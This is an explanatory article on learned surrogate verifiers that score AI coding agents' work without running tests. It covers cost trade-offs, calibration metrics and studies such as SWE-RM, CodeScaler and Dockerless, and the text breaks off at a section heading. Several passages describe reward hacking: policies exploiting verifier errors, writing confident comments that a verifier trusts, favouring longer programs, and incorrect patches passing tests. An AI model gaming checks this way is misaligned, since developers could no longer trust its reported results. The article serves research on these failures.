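# Learned surrogate verifiers in place of tests, simulations and proof checks

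## What a surrogate verifier is and when the real check costs too much

A surrogate verifier is a trained model that predicts whether a piece of work would pass a test, without running the test. Developers of AI systems build surrogates because the checks they trust most all involve running something. Programmers execute a program to see whether it works, and researchers train a network with both the old and new methods to see whether the new one is better. Engineers run a physical simulation to find out whether a bracket will bend. Mathematicians who want to be certain of a proof can run a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only when every step follows by fixed logical rules.

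An executable check, or real check, decides whether an output is good by running something, such as a test, a simulation or a proof checker. Real checks can be slow, and training an AI system requires a great many of them. A surrogate gives a verdict faster but is sometimes wrong. Whether it is worth using depends on how much time and computation the real check takes, how many verdicts the developer needs and which mistakes the surrogate makes.

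### What the real check decides

Software repair is the standard case. An AI system is given an issue, which is a bug report or feature request from a software project, and responds with a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) give the usual rule in *SWE-World*: the patch gets a reward of 1 if every required unit test passes and 0 otherwise. Some of these tests reproduce the bug and must start to pass, while the others passed before the patch and must still pass. A system's resolve rate is the share of issues for which its final patch passes all the required tests.

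These verdicts are good evidence, but they can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors by automatic verifiers, describes an attack on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software issues. For 28.5% of those tasks, the attack found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be incorrect. Lean, one of the main proof checkers, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement matches the original problem. A surrogate that copied the real check perfectly would copy these faults too. From here on, a "correct" output is one that the real check accepts, because the surrogate learns to predict that verdict.

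### Why training needs so many verdicts

The policy is the model a developer is training or searching over, and a rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. A coding agent's rollout may include dozens of commands and edits before the patch is ready.

The simplest use of a verifier is selection. In best-of-N, the policy produces N outputs for the same task, the verifier scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 16, the verifier has to score 16 outputs, 15 of which the developer discards.

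Reinforcement learning needs far more. Here the policy makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the usual method in work on surrogates. It draws a group of rollouts for each task and gives each rollout an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one rollout in a group of four passes its tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the update makes the successful behaviour more likely and the failed behaviour less likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from four resource-intensive checks. Li and Shi (2026) explain in *RLVP* that all-fail groups are common early in training on long tasks, and that all-pass groups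 are just as useless near the end.

Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026) write in *ObsSpec* that each policy update needs hundreds or even thousands of rollouts. Their test batches hold 16 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 256 rollouts, and they train their policies for 500 updates. At that batch size, one training run needs 128,000 final verdicts.

### Where the cost lies

Some executable checks take few resources to run. A short programming exercise needs only an interpreter and a few test cases, so *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classes its oracle, meaning whatever supplies the true answer, as cheap. The paper classes the oracle for issues in full software projects as expensive.

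A project's tests will not run until the project runs, and that requires the right version of every library it depends on. Developers usually arrange this with a container, a sealed software environment that holds the project and everything it needs, commonly built with Docker. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) list the work for each repository: build the container's image, resolve the dependencies, find the relevant tests, and write the scripts that run them and the parsers that extract the results.

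Attempts to build working environments often fail. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports an automated procedure that produced working environments for 3,846 of about 6,380 tasks, or 60%. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presents 2,438 tasks with working environments, from 11 Python projects, alongside 64,689 issues from 358 projects without any. Zeng and colleagues point out that private and legacy codebases may have no usable tests, in which case there is no real check to run.

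Building the environments can be expensive. *daVinci-Env* (2026) estimates that a ten-day construction run on 64 machines cost $891,000, or $19.66 per task, nearly all of it for GPUs. Generating and executing trial solutions to pick tasks of suitable difficulty added about $576,000. Storage also adds up, but sharing images between tasks can greatly reduce it. According to figures in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), SWE-Gym uses a separate image for each of its roughly 2,400 tasks and takes about 6 terabytes, while SWE-smith shares images and fits 50,000 tasks into about 295 gigabytes.

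A developer does this set-up work once per task. Machine-learning experiments, by contrast, need modest set-up but take very long to run. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* that a single run can take up to 9 hours on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from public competitions. *IdleSpec* (2026) finds that tool execution on the same benchmark takes more than 12.5 times as long as the model's reasoning. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 12 hours per task, and it spent an average of 9.94 hours executing programs.

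Even quick commands can add up to long waits. The terminal agents that Montgomery and colleagues study spend 47.1% of their time waiting for the sandbox, the isolated machine that runs their commands. Large training jobs keep hundreds to thousands of such environments open at once. *RollArt* (2025) reports that when environments time out, start-up alone takes 78% of rollout time.

Meanwhile, the expensive GPUs sit idle. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports average GPU utilization of 45.2% in veRL, a widely used training framework, and 93.2% in a system that runs rollouts and training asynchronously. The second system keeps its GPUs busy through better scheduling, without a learned checker. Estimates of what a surrogate saves should therefore compare it with a well-scheduled real check, since scheduling alone would recover some of the idle time.

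Physical simulation is slow because the solver must solve its equations at many points in space and over many small time steps, and a finer grid makes the run longer. Real-world trials are slow because they happen in real time. Li and Shi give the example of an agent that phones a bank on a customer's behalf, where nobody can speed up or replay the call.

Most of the work in checking a proof written in ordinary prose is translating it into a formal language. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle as sound and deterministic verifiers. But these programs accept only formal languages, and mathematicians mostly write prose. Somebody must first formalize the argument, which means translating every definition and step into code the checker can process.

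### Three designs for a surrogate

The plainest surrogate takes in the task and the output and returns a score. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, built one that takes a task description and two machine-learning programs and gives, in a single pass, the probability that each would do better if executed. A language model can produce a score too. The developer asks for a one-word verdict and compares the model's raw preference for "yes", ℓ₁, with its raw preference for "no", ℓ₀:

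score = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁))

A scoring model's result lies between 0 and 1. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) reports that most surrogates for code execution have been scoring models and that these remain brittle. Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour can make the score inaccurate.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so it can turn slight differences between a surrogate's continuous scores into full-sized advantages. Suppose that four patches all fail their tests, and that the surrogate scores them 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The tests would have given all four a zero, and the policy would have learned nothing. With the surrogate's scores, the policy can learn something useful if the differences track which patch came closest to working, but it learns noise if they don't. Zeng and colleagues average several independent evaluations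 of each patch to make the reward less noisy.

In a second design, the verifier reasons before it gives a verdict. The judge that Zheng and colleagues test writes an argument about two programs, then names the likely winner and states its confidence. The verifier in *Dockerless* writes questions about a patch, sends sub-agents to search the repository for evidence, and then gives a verdict. Both are generative verifiers, which are language-model surrogates that give their verdict as text or as the probability of a verdict token, with or without written reasoning first.

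Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that written reasoning did little for the smallest but was essential for the largest. Model size alone doesn't determine whether reasoning helps, however. Lee and colleagues tested a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters on pairs of machine-learning programs. It picked the better program 52.8% of the time without reasoning and 53.1% with it, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

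The remaining design, the learned simulator, predicts what the environment would return. One model in *SWE-World* predicts a command's printed output, error messages and exit code, and another writes a test report on the finished patch before giving a verdict. Ko and colleagues trained a model to predict everything a machine-learning program would print to the terminal, including error traces, training logs and the validation score. A predicted error message can help the policy repair its program, which a score alone cannot do, but a simulator has much more output to predict correctly.

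Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much such predictions can help. A simulator computes its prediction from the task and the code, so the prediction adds no information about the winner beyond what they already contain. A choice based on a predicted run therefore cannot beat the best possible direct choice from the same inputs. But the theorem compares ideal decision rules. A real network of limited size may still judge better after working through an intermediate step, so experiments are needed to find out which design comes closer to the limit.

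### Cheaper checks that still run something

Developers can also save money by running a reduced version of the real check. They can use a smaller test suite, train on a tenth of the data, or simulate on a coarser grid. These reduced checks are not surrogates. Lee and colleagues count training a candidate program on a subsample of the data as execution, because it produces new evidence about the candidate that was not in the text. A surrogate's verdict is based on the text and on what the surrogate learned from earlier runs.

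A reduced test suite and a learned surrogate make different errors. If a developer keeps 50 of 500 deterministic tests, any patch that passes all 500 also passes the 50, so the smaller suite can err only by accepting a bad patch. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these samples were wrong programs. A surrogate can also reject correct patches, and its errors may depend on superficial features of the code.

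Shrinking the real check and replacing it with a surrogate also save different things. Fifty tests need the same container as 500, so a smaller suite doesn't reduce the work of building environments, while a surrogate can avoid that work altogether. For a nine-hour training run, though, using a small part of the data may save most of those hours and still provide real evidence.

A more cautious approach always runs the real command. Montgomery and colleagues have a small model predict each command's output while the command is executing, so that the policy can start its next step early. If the prediction doesn't exactly match the real output, they discard that early work. Predictions matched in 66.4% of attempts. This approach keeps false outputs out of the training data, but it reduced the agents' total time by only 9.3% for a smaller policy and 14.2% for a larger one.

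### When a surrogate pays for itself

Suppose one real check costs 1 unit and one surrogate verdict costs 0.02. The developer does not fully trust the surrogate, so they audit it by running the real check on a chosen sample of the outputs it has scored. If they audit a tenth of the outputs, the average cost per output is 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12 units, which saves 0.88 compared with running the real check on every output.

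Building the surrogate takes a fixed amount of compute, which offsets part of that saving. The surrogate learns from outputs whose true verdicts are known, and each verdict requires a real run. Suppose that the developer needs 20,000 labelled runs and that training the surrogate takes as much compute as 2,000 more. The total is equivalent to 22,000 real runs. Each surrogate check saves 0.88 of a real run, so the developer breaks even after 22,000 / 0.88 = 25,000 checks. A developer who needs fewer is better off running the real check.

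More generally, if a surrogate takes the equivalent of F real checks to set up and s real checks per verdict, and a share a of its verdicts is audited with the real check, it breaks even after F / (1 − s − a) verdicts. With F = 22,000 and s + a = 0.12, a training run with 128,000 verdicts would take the equivalent of 22,000 + 0.12 × 128,000 = 37,360 real checks, against 128,000 without the surrogate.

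Audits make up five-sixths of the running cost in this example. A surrogate that cost nothing to run would lower the break-even point only to about 24,400 checks, whereas auditing half of the outputs would raise it to about 45,800. A confidence gate accepts the surrogate's verdict when the surrogate's confidence is high and runs the real check otherwise. The share of outputs that the gate sends to the real check also counts towards a in the formula.

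In practice, s varies widely. Montgomery and colleagues predicted a command's output in 0.10 seconds on average, while executing the command took 1.69 seconds, so s was about 0.06 when measured in elapsed time. When the real check is a nine-hour training run, s is close to zero. The ratio may be different when measured in money, since tests mostly run on ordinary processors and surrogates mostly run on GPUs.

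The upfront work of building a surrogate depends mostly on where the labels come from. Ko and colleagues trained on 497,056 logged runs, and the training took 43 hours on eight GPUs. A team that already has such logs only has to do the training, but a team that has to execute half a million runs to get labels would break even only after the surrogate had replaced at least roughly another half a million checks. Comparisons require fewer runs per label, because one executed program can appear in many pairs. Zheng and colleagues drew 18,438 labelled pairs from 895 programs, and Lee and colleagues needed only 5,000 of those pairs and 33 GPU-hours to train their surrogate.

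All of this prices a verdict and leaves out the price of a wrong one.

### Measuring the errors

A surrogate that accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2. Youden's J is TPR minus FPR, here 0.6. When J = 0, the surrogate accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often, so its verdict carries no information. Gupta and Joshi explain that, in training, purely random errors multiply the learning signal by J.

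One might expect 80% of the accepted outputs to be correct. That depends on how many were correct to begin with. Here is the same surrogate on two batches of 1,000 outputs:

| | Half of all outputs correct | A fifth of all outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 |
| Accepted outputs that are correct | 80% | 50% |
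| Youden's J | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AUC | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.19 |

The surrogate is the same in both columns, but the second batch has many more bad outputs for it to accept by mistake. The problem is worse on hard tasks. One model in *SWE-World* starts with a resolve rate of 6.2%, and at that rate only about 21% of the outputs this surrogate accepted would be correct.

Most surrogates give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold can lower both TPR and FPR, so a measure that does not depend on the threshold is useful. AUC is the probability that a random correct output scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose the surrogate in the table gives every output it accepts a score of 0.8 and every output it rejects a score of 0.2. A correct output then scores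 higher than an incorrect one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. AUC does not depend on the proportion of outputs that are correct.

Calibration does depend on the mix. A surrogate is calibrated if outputs it scores at 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the score and the share of outputs with that score that are correct. In the first batch, the scores match these shares exactly. In the second, outputs scored at 0.8 are correct half of the time and outputs scored at 0.2 about 6% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.19. A confidence gate tuned on the first batch would therefore rely on the surrogate far too much in the second.

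In practice, a model's confidence can far exceed its accuracy. Before any training on executed programs, the model Lee and colleagues started from had an average confidence of 0.89 but was right 54.5% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.345. The training reduced the ECE to 0.025.

Each of these figures measures the surrogate on a fixed set of outputs, but training a policy changes the outputs. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A policy trained on a surrogate's score learns to produce outputs the surrogate accepts, so the score can keep rising while the quality of the work falls.

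Overoptimization begins when the surrogate's scores and the real check's results diverge. Reward hacking is when a policy raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in the check, and it can happen with real checks as well as surrogates. GRPO doesn't prevent either one. Gupta and Joshi observe that it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. If the policy finds a feature that the surrogate always accepts, a false positive rate that was 0.2 before training can rise towards 1.

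## SWE-RM: scoring a coding agent's work without running the tests

SWE-RM is a surrogate verifier for software repair. It estimates the probability that a coding agent's patch would pass the tests, using the full record of the agent's attempt at the issue. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) tried it both for selecting the best of several patches and as a reward for training a policy. They found that a surrogate that selects patches well can still ruin a training run when used as the reward.

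### How SWE-RM scores an attempt

A trajectory records the agent's instructions, comments and commands in one rollout, and the output of every command. SWE-RM takes as input the trajectory, followed by the final patch and the question of whether the assistant resolved the user's request. It outputs a single token, YES or NO.

SWE-RM computes its score with the yes/no formula given earlier. If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to YES and 0.18 to NO, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. SWE-RM writes no reasoning first, so scoring takes a single pass over the input, which can be up to 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

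The training labels come from real tests. Shum and colleagues had Alibaba's coding models Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, along with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, attempt issues from public collections, producing more than 400,000 trajectories. A trajectory counts as a success if its patch passes the tests that reproduce the bug. Removing unusable attempts, such as incomplete ones and ones with malformed commands, left about 100,000. Training SWE-RM to predict the right token took about 20 hours on four GPU machines.

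SWE-RM replaces only the final test run. The policy still executes commands while it works on an issue, so developers have to build a working environment for each task. *Dockerless* and *SWE-World* aim to remove this requirement.

### Earlier verifiers for coding agents

The YES/NO design comes from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. Its verifier, a model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 2,636 trajectories, half of them successful. The coding agent resolved 20.6% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue, and 32.0% when the verifier chose among 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 42.8% of the issues, so the verifier achieved about half the gain possible with perfect selection.

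Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, trained a verifier to give a score after every action. The final action's target score is 1 if the patch passes all tests and 0 if it fails, and each earlier action's target is 0.99 times the next action's. In a successful attempt with 50 actions, the first action's target is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61. Choosing among five attempts with this verifier raised the resolve rate of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, from 60.6% to 66.4%.

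*R2E-Gym* (2025) compared a trained verifier with tests that another model wrote for each issue. Its policy resolved 34.4% of issues with one attempt. Choosing among 26 attempts raised this to 42.8% with the verifier, 43.7% with the model-written tests, and 51.0% with both combined. The combination did better because the two methods had different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the written tests could distinguish the leading correct patches from the leading incorrect ones, which left many patches tied, and the verifier's continuous score could break those ties.

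The verifier relied heavily on what the agent wrote about its own work. When *R2E-Gym* trained a verifier on the patch alone, without the rest of the trajectory, the best-of-26 result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt that it accepted, the verifier's attention was concentrated on passages where the agent said the fix worked. Using such a verifier as a training reward is risky because a policy can learn to write confident comments more easily than correct patches.

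Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports a resolve rate of 42.2% with one attempt and 59% with selection among several. Like *R2E-Gym*, DeepSWE combines a trained verifier with model-written tests. Shum and colleagues compared its two parts, the SWE-Gym verifier and SWE-RM on the same set of attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, with 32 attempts per issue:

| Method of selection | Runs tests? | AUC | ECE | Best-of-32 resolve rate |
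|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | No | – | – | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym verifier | No | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE verifier | No | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| DeepSWE written tests | Yes | – | – | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | No | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

Both older verifiers did slightly worse than making a single attempt, possibly in part because they could not process long trajectories. The SWE-Gym verifier was built for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the trajectories fit. When Shum and colleagues restricted SWE-RM to 32,000 tokens, its result fell to 67.4%, barely better than one attempt. At 64,000 tokens, 88.3% of trajectories fit and the result was 70.6%. Input length explains less of the gap with DeepSWE's verifier, which accepts 76,000 tokens but reached only 66.2%.

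### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Before building the final SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues trained two smaller-scale surrogates, Verifier A and Verifier B, on 20,000 trajectories each. The two were almost equally good at choosing the best of several patches. But when the researchers used them as training rewards, the policy trained with Verifier A improved smoothly, while training with Verifier B became unstable and eventually collapsed. Shum and colleagues then measured how the two surrogates scored all the attempts, including the ones that best-of-N would discard:

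| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N gain | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Successes to failures in its training data | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Models that produced its training data | Several | Claude only |
| Result when used as a reward | Steady improvement | Collapse |

Best-of-N depends only on which patch scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. Suppose that a policy makes four attempts at an issue, and two of the patches are correct. Here are the scores from two imaginary surrogates, with the advantages that GRPO would calculate from them:

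| Patch | Surrogate X: score | Surrogate X: advantage | Surrogate Y: score | Surrogate Y: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.93 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −1.67 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.19 |

Both surrogates select the same correct patch, so best-of-N gives the same result with either. But training the policy with Surrogate Y makes both wrong patches more likely, and the largest update makes a correct patch less likely.

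AUC picks up this kind of error because it measures how often a correct attempt outscores an incorrect one. With an AUC of 0.669, Verifier B puts about 33% of such pairs in the wrong order, against 24% for Verifier A. But Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all attempts at all 500 issues, so many of the pairs compare attempts at different issues. A surrogate can order those correctly just by giving higher scores to attempts at easier issues. GRPO only compares attempts at the same issue, so an AUC calculated within each issue would be a better guide to training.

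The role of calibration is less clear. Shum and colleagues argue in an appendix that a calibrated score gives, on average, the same policy update as the true verdicts would, but calibration alone does not guarantee a useful update. If 30% of a policy's patches are correct and a surrogate scores every patch 0.3, the surrogate's ECE is zero, but every advantage is also zero, so the policy learns nothing.

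Bad calibration can also be harmless. If a surrogate scores every patch 0.2 too high, its ECE is 0.2, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the error. Errors do damage when they differ between attempts at the same issue, for example when the surrogate gives higher scores to patches with confident comments. A high ECE can be a sign of such errors, but ECE doesn't measure them directly.

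Verifier B also had a lower AUC and different training data, so the experiment can't show how much of the collapse came from calibration. The result is still a good reason not to choose a training reward by its best-of-N gain alone.

### What makes a better surrogate

Shum and colleagues then varied the training data one factor at a time. The ECE fell from 0.481 with 500 trajectories to 0.067 with 100,000, although it was higher with 5,000 trajectories (0.232) than with 2,000 (0.158). Best-of-N selection improved until about 25,000 trajectories and then levelled off, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have stopped collecting data too early.

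When the surrogate was trained on a small dataset, choosing from more patches could make the final choice worse. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unusual trajectory that the surrogate has not learned to judge, and best-of-N will select a bad patch if the surrogate mistakenly gives it a high enough score.

The ratio of successes to failures mattered most for calibration. These are the results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, with the total amount of training data held fixed:

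| Successes to failures | AUC | ECE | Best-of-32 resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The resolve rates differ by at most 2.4 points, or 12 of 500 issues, while the ECE varies more than fourfold. The best ratio for selection, 1:4, has more than twice the ECE of 2:1.

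Part of this pattern probably comes from the policy's success rate. Qwen3-Coder-Max resolves 67% of the issues, which matches the share of successes in the 2:1 data. In the 1:8 data only 11% of trajectories are successes, so a surrogate trained on them learns to predict failure. The 2:1 ratio might therefore work badly for a policy that seldom succeeds. The match can't be the whole explanation, though, since 2:1 also gave better calibration than 1:1 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which resolves about half of the issues.

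Training the surrogate on trajectories from several models also helped. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a surrogate trained on Flash's own trajectories had an ECE of 0.148, and one trained on Claude's had 0.113. Mixing the two sets reduced the ECE to 0.033 and raised the AUC from under 0.79 to 0.804. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, the mixture gave the best AUC but not the best calibration or selection. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* had earlier found that mixed data improved selection. Its verifier reached about 27% at best-of-8 with mixed data, but levelled off around 22% with trajectories from other models only.

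### Training with and without the tests

For the main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM with the real tests. If s is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the reward is:

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if the agent finishes but the patch fails
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

A passing patch gets a reward of at least 1 and a failing patch at most 1, so SWE-RM's score can't lift a failing patch above a passing one. Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of safeguard for learned rewards in general, and warn against weighted sums in which a high learned score can make up for failed tests.

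SWE-RM's score has the most influence when all attempts at an issue have the same test result. The policy would learn nothing from such a group if the reward came only from tests. It can still learn from the combined reward, but if every attempt finished, the advantages depend entirely on SWE-RM's scores, and nothing corrects errors in those scores.

The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the researchers had first trained on examples of agent work. They used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates advantages in the same way. After training, the policy made one attempt at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 54.8% with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. The gap of 3 points is 15 issues, so chance could account for some of it, but the combined reward also came out ahead on the four other benchmarks:

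| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated surrogate alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The best run still executed the tests on every patch, so it did not reduce testing. SWE-RM added information to the test results but required extra computation.

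The run with SWE-RM alone is the most relevant one for a developer who wants to stop running tests. On SWE-bench Verified, that policy improved faster at first than the one trained on tests but converged less well later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in SWE-RM's scores. On the other four benchmarks, it stayed within about a point of the policy trained on tests. That is a good result for a surrogate, but SWE-RM itself took a lot of data to train. If the stated batch size of 64 refers to issues, 100 training steps with 16 attempts per issue produce 102,400 trajectories. Shum and colleagues collected about four times that many to train SWE-RM, so it would have to replace the tests in several training runs before it saved any executions.

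The policy trained with the poorly calibrated surrogate scored 8 to 15 points lower than the one trained on tests. This surrogate was as good at selection as the others, but it had a lower AUC as well as worse calibration. It was trained on only 5,000 trajectories, all generated by Claude on issues from one collection. The result is strong evidence against using an undertrained surrogate as a reward, but again it doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

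A later method still ranks passes above failures but doesn't train a separate surrogate. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the policy compare pairs of its own trajectories that had the same test result, then turns these preferences into small adjustments to the reward. This improved Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live, though the method also depends on running the tests.

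### Faults that come with the labels

SWE-RM is trained on test results, so it also learns the tests' errors. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that automated pipelines build most training tasks without checking the quality of the tests. To clean the labels, they removed every issue that no attempt had solved, since such failures often come from overly strict tests or vague descriptions. This filter can't catch lenient tests that pass a wrong patch and so give its trajectory a YES label.

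The researchers expect a large and varied dataset to average out noise in the test-based labels. That is plausible for random errors but not for systematic ones. If the tests in most projects don't check how a program handles bad input, SWE-RM will learn to give such handling little weight. Its AUC won't reveal the problem, because the evaluation also uses test results as the truth.

Passing the tests may also be a poor guide to what users want. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers on benchmark trajectories and tried them on sessions with real OpenHands users. The verifiers' AUC was 0.45 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The researchers then trained on code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change. According to OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), this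 raised the AUC to 0.69, compared with 0.58 for training on whether users merged the change.

Only about 4% of the sessions' work segments had a code-survival label. To make use of the rest, Wang and colleagues had another language model mark each segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or user frustration, and trained their verifier to predict these features along with code survival. On SWE-bench Verified issues with both successful and failed attempts, the verifier picked a successful attempt out of eight 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Code survival is an imperfect measure of quality, since users may keep bad code or rewrite good code for reasons unrelated to quality.

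### CodeScaler: short programs instead of whole projects

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for programming-contest problems, where each solution is a single short program. Policies trained with it did better on average than those trained with real tests.

The labels again came from tests. Zhu and colleagues first trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters by GRPO, using real tests on 24,000 verified problems, and kept the programs it wrote along the way. From these they formed 52,574 pairs, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed at least one. If the surrogate gives the passing program a score of r₁ and the failing program a score of r₀, the predicted probability that the first is better is:

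P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀)))

Training maximizes this probability across all pairs. A lead of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The researchers also added pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem, so that a policy couldn't earn a high score with good code that didn't answer the question.

Two further rules protect the policy's training. A program that doesn't parse, meaning it breaks the programming language's grammar, gets a reward of 0. Any other program gets ln(1 + exp(r)), where r is its score. This is always positive, so a program that parses always earns more than one that doesn't. A score of −2, for example, earns about 0.13.

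In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, replacing tests with CodeScaler as the reward raised the average score over four benchmarks from 37.01 to 38.56 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and from 39.12 to 43.35 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. Two existing reward models did much worse than tests with the smaller policy, scoring 29.33 and 33.19.

CodeScaler, a surrogate trained on test results, beat the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to its finer-grained scores, which can distinguish between programs that all pass or all fail. But CodeScaler also had an initial advantage, because it began as a general reward model and its labels came from an earlier training run that had executed tests on the same problems. The comparison therefore doesn't show that developers could have skipped the tests from the beginning.

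CodeScaler is more clearly useful on problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 new problems and trained the smaller policy on these and the original 24,000. Its average reached 39.60, which is 14.64 points above the untrained model but only 1.04 above the policy trained with CodeScaler on the original problems alone.

The quality of the labels made a larger difference. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of the surrogate on results from synthetic tests written by a language model. Policies trained with this version scored 11.58 on problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 15.95 for the original. One synthetic problem they examined allows inputs up to 30, but its tests stop at 9. A program that becomes far too slow on larger inputs passes all of these tests, and a surrogate trained on that result would learn to score it as correct.

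Rishubi's *CodeRM-NT* trains a surrogate on another language model's judgements instead of test labels. This avoids faulty tests but exposes the surrogate to the judge's errors. Policies trained with this surrogate scored 0.1 to 1.0 points higher on average than policies trained with synthetic tests.

CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose among eight programs, while a method that writes and runs its own tests took 3.20 seconds. Writing the tests took about two-thirds of that time and running them took about 1.1 seconds, so for a developer who already has similar tests, CodeScaler would be about 3.5 times as fast rather than 10 times. The time saved per verdict is modest because short programs run quickly.

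CodeScaler also provides some evidence about calibration. Its scores aren't probabilities, and its training formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same problem, so adding 5 to every score wouldn't affect it. Policies still trained stably with these scores as the reward, which suggests that a reward mainly needs to rank attempts at the same problem correctly. CodeScaler scored a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, though Zhu and colleagues measured this on the set of problems that supplied its training data.

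The incorrect programs that CodeScaler still ranked first in their group were 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first. In one case, it gave a correct solution of 278 characters a score of 3.97 and an incorrect one of 661 characters a score of 7.53. A policy could exploit this by writing longer programs. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues extended one training run from 250 steps to 650, and both CodeScaler's score and the share of programs that passed real tests kept rising.

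## Dockerless: judging a patch by reading the repository

Unlike SWE-RM, Dockerless doesn't need a separate working environment for each task. The agent works in one minimal Linux image that holds the project's files but not the libraries it depends on. A trained verifier then judges the patch by reading the code. The verifier also needs a reference patch, a fix already known to be correct. For a past issue, this is usually the change the project's developers accepted.

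Coding agents keep most of their ability without a working environment. When Zeng and colleagues removed the environments for four leading language models on three benchmarks, resolve rates fell by an average of 7.1 points and by at most 13.9.

### From questions to a verdict

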